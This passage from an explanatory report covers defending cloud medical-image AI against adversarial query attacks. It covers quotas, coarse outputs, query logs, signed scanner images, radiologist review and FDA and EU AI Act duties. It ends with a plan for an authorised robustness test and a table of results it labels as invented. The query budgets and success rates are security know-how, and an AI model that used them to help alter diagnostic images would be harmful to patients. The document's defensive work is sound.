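A provider would start by identifying its users, because quotas and query logs both depend on knowing who sent each image. Limiting the output, signing images and having people read the images add protection, but each changes clinical work more than these measures do.

#### Identified accounts and quotas

Each account should belong to a known person or hospital system and have only the permissions it needs. The FDA recommends different privileges for different roles, automatic timeouts for inactive sessions where the setting allows, and multi-factor authentication for privileged users such as service technicians. These measures take up clinicians' time. A radiologist who has to log in again between patients may leave a session open for colleagues, which makes the access log less reliable.

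Quotas should follow the customer's real workload. If a hospital sends 200 chest X-rays a day and has a quota of 400, an attacker could use the 200 spare queries each day. An attack of 582 queries would finish on the third day. Koga and Takemoto's universal perturbation for X-rays, which takes one to two million queries, would need about 14 to 27 years. The quota stops an attacker from preparing one perturbation for all patients, but barely delays an attack on a single image. A lower limit on how often a user can resubmit the same examination would help more, provided the service doesn't identify examinations by a number that the attacker can change.

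A strict quota could block the analysis of patients' scans after a major accident, or when a hospital reanalyses old images. The FDA lists availability as a security objective alongside authorisation and confidentiality. If a hospital account exceeds its quota, it is safer to alert a person and keep analysing urgent cases.

#### Coarser outputs

A provider can return a category instead of a score, which makes score-based attacks much harder but leaves label-only attacks possible. Radiologists also lose a lot of useful information. If the model labels every score above 0.5 as pneumonia, a radiologist sees the same result for a patient at 0.52 and one at 0.97. The radiologist can't read the second patient's scan first, treat the first result with more suspicion, or choose a threshold that suits a ward with many seriously ill patients.

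Three or four bands, such as "low", "uncertain" and "high", keep part of the information in an exact score. The service could also show exact scores only inside the clinician's viewer and return bands to other software. This does not protect against an attacker who has a clinician's account, so it works best when few accounts can both upload their own files and see exact scores.

It is harder to reduce the detail in outlines of tumours or organs, because people often use the software to see their shape. Even if the software withholds the probabilities used to draw an outline, the attacker still gets a detailed output, as the 500-query attack on thyroid images showed.

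#### Query logs and review

A useful log records the account, time, examination, model version and output for each query, along with an image fingerprint for finding similar images. A reviewer can then look for an account that repeatedly submits slightly different versions of one image. The FDA recommends storing logs outside the device and recording events such as login attempts and unusual traffic.

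As with video, ordinary use also produces near-duplicates. Staff resend files after a network failure, and a patient in intensive care may have a chest X-ray every day. At 10,000 examinations a day and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, reviewers would receive ten false alarms a day. If each took ten minutes, they would take an hour and 40 minutes in total.

Storing full images makes review easier but leaves the provider with more patient data to protect. Storing fingerprints instead reduces the privacy risk, but a radiologist can't use them to judge whether an image looks altered. The FDA advises weighing benefits and risks before a security response affects the device's normal functions, so a reviewer should normally check an alarm before the service blocks a hospital.

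#### Signed images from the scanner onward

Finlayson and colleagues suggest storing a hash, a short code computed from the data, when the scanner captures an image. Before analysing the image, the service recomputes the hash and compares it with the stored one. An attacker who can alter both the image and its stored hash would defeat the check, so the scanner should also sign the hash with a secret key.

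Accepting only images with a valid signature from a scanner could stop the query attack itself as well as the final forgery. The service would reject every perturbed image, so the attacker would get no scores to compare. The protection depends on keeping the signing keys secret and leaving no way to submit unsigned images.

A signature doesn't prove that an image shows the right patient or that the scanner had suitable settings. The FDA likewise notes that cryptographic checks verify the integrity of data but not its validity. The attack on ultrasound settings described earlier could produce a correctly signed image if the software signed it after processing. A phone offers even less protection, because its owner can photograph an altered picture on a screen.

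Signing images is difficult in clinical practice mainly because software makes legitimate changes to them. It compresses images, removes patients' names and converts files between formats, and some of these steps alter the pixels. Each approved step would have to check the old signature and add a new one. Patients also arrive with scans from hospitals that don't sign them. Those patients still need a diagnosis, so the hospital should send unsigned images to a radiologist with either no automated result or a clearly marked one.

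Filtering every image to remove perturbations would make signatures unnecessary, but it is riskier for medical images than for ordinary photographs. Dong and colleagues warn that the features that determine a diagnosis often occupy only a few pixels, so a filter is more likely to remove them.

#### Human reading

A radiologist who reads the image independently can catch a wrong result even if the perturbation is invisible, because the pneumonia or tumour is still visible. The protection is strongest if the radiologist records an opinion before seeing the model's answer, but this takes longer and loses some of the benefit of automation. If the model decides which scans a person reads first, a false "normal" can delay treatment even if someone eventually reads the scan. An autonomous system, such as the first one the FDA approved, in 2018, removes the human check.

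Random checks cost less and work well against fraud, which is most profitable when repeated. Reviewers who read a random 5% of cases have a 5% chance of selecting any given altered image, but if a clinic submits 50, they have about a 92% chance of selecting at least one. They still have to notice that the diagnosis is wrong, which is hardest in borderline cases.

### What regulators ask for

In the United States, software that analyses medical images generally can't avoid device regulation on the grounds that it advises doctors. The legal exemption for clinical decision support excludes software intended to analyse a medical image, according to Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*.

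The FDA's current cybersecurity guidance, dated 3 February 2026, explicitly covers devices with AI and cloud services, but its recommendations are not binding. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets binding requirements for "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats. A manufacturer applying to sell such a device must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after release, including a process for outsiders to report them. The manufacturer must also list the device's software components and maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security.

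The guidance recommends testing a device with misuse cases, unexpected inputs and penetration tests, in which testers try to break into the system. Its list of tests doesn't name query attacks, but a manufacturer that identifies them as a threat can include tests of them in its evidence that the safeguards work. The guidance also explains why a low error rate on ordinary images isn't enough. A fault may be so rare in normal use that its risk seems acceptable, but an attacker can look for it and trigger it continuously.

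FDA's separate draft guidance on AI-enabled devices runs to 67 pages and covers the whole life of a product, from development and risk management to the user interface, according to Al-Faruque (2025) in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*. FDA put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal year 2026, and the director of its device centre has said the centre plans to issue it, as MedTech Dive reported. AI is also among the guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. FDA (2026) was still asking for comments on a discussion paper on generative AI in August.

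Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, these systems must include measures against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model err. The article doesn't set a perturbation bound, a query budget or an acceptable attack success rate, so the manufacturer has to justify its own.

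These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices. Manufacturers should check the amended text for how the Act's duties fit with the EU's medical device rules.

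### An authorised robustness test

Suppose a provider wants to test a cloud service that labels chest X-rays "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" and returns a score. The test could run as follows.

1. Permission. The provider signs a document that names the testers, systems, accounts, dates and permitted attacks, and a person who can stop the test. If another company hosts the service, the testers also need its agreement. They should be independent of the developers.
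2. An isolated copy. The provider installs the same model, image processing and safeguards on separate servers, with no connection to patient records or billing. The test then can't delay a real scan or put an altered image into someone's file.
3. De-identified images. The hospital removes names and dates from the file headers and from any text in the pictures. The testers select 100 X-rays with pneumonia and 100 without, all correctly classified, from several scanners. None of the images should come from the model's training data.
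4. Bound and budget. The testers allow each pixel to change by up to 8 of 256 grey levels, measured after the software has converted the image for the model. They allow 5,000 queries per image, which makes at most one million queries per attack. At 20 queries per second, that takes about 14 hours.
5. Clinical review. Two radiologists diagnose a mixture of original and altered images without knowing which is which, and say whether each one looks unusual. If an alteration hides the pneumonia from them too, the model's new answer may be a reasonable reading of the picture, and the testers exclude that case.
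6. Reporting. The testers give the results by direction of error and number of queries. As FDA recommends for penetration tests, the report also covers the testers' independence and expertise, and the scope, duration and methods of the test.

These invented results, before the clinical review, show how the provider could use the report:

| Test | Pneumonia missed, out of 100 | False pneumonia, out of 100 |
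|---|---|---|
| Random noise within the bound | 2 | 4 |
| Transfer attack, no queries | 9 | 21 |
| Label-only attack, 200 queries | 10 | 24 |
| Score-based attack, 200 queries | 14 | 38 |
| Score-based attack, 5,000 queries | 41 | 83 |

Limiting an attacker to 200 queries per image would reduce the missed cases from 41 to 14. Hiding the scores as well would reduce them only to 10, because a transfer attack causes nine without any queries. The provider might therefore enforce the limit, keep showing radiologists the scores, and retrain the model to resist transferred perturbations.

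The provider should receive the altered images through a secure channel and keep them out of clinical archives. If the weakness affects a product already in use, the provider follows its vulnerability process to decide when to inform hospitals and what they should do until a fix is ready. The testers then repeat the attacks on the corrected version. The FDA recommends further testing at regular intervals based on the risk, such as once a year.
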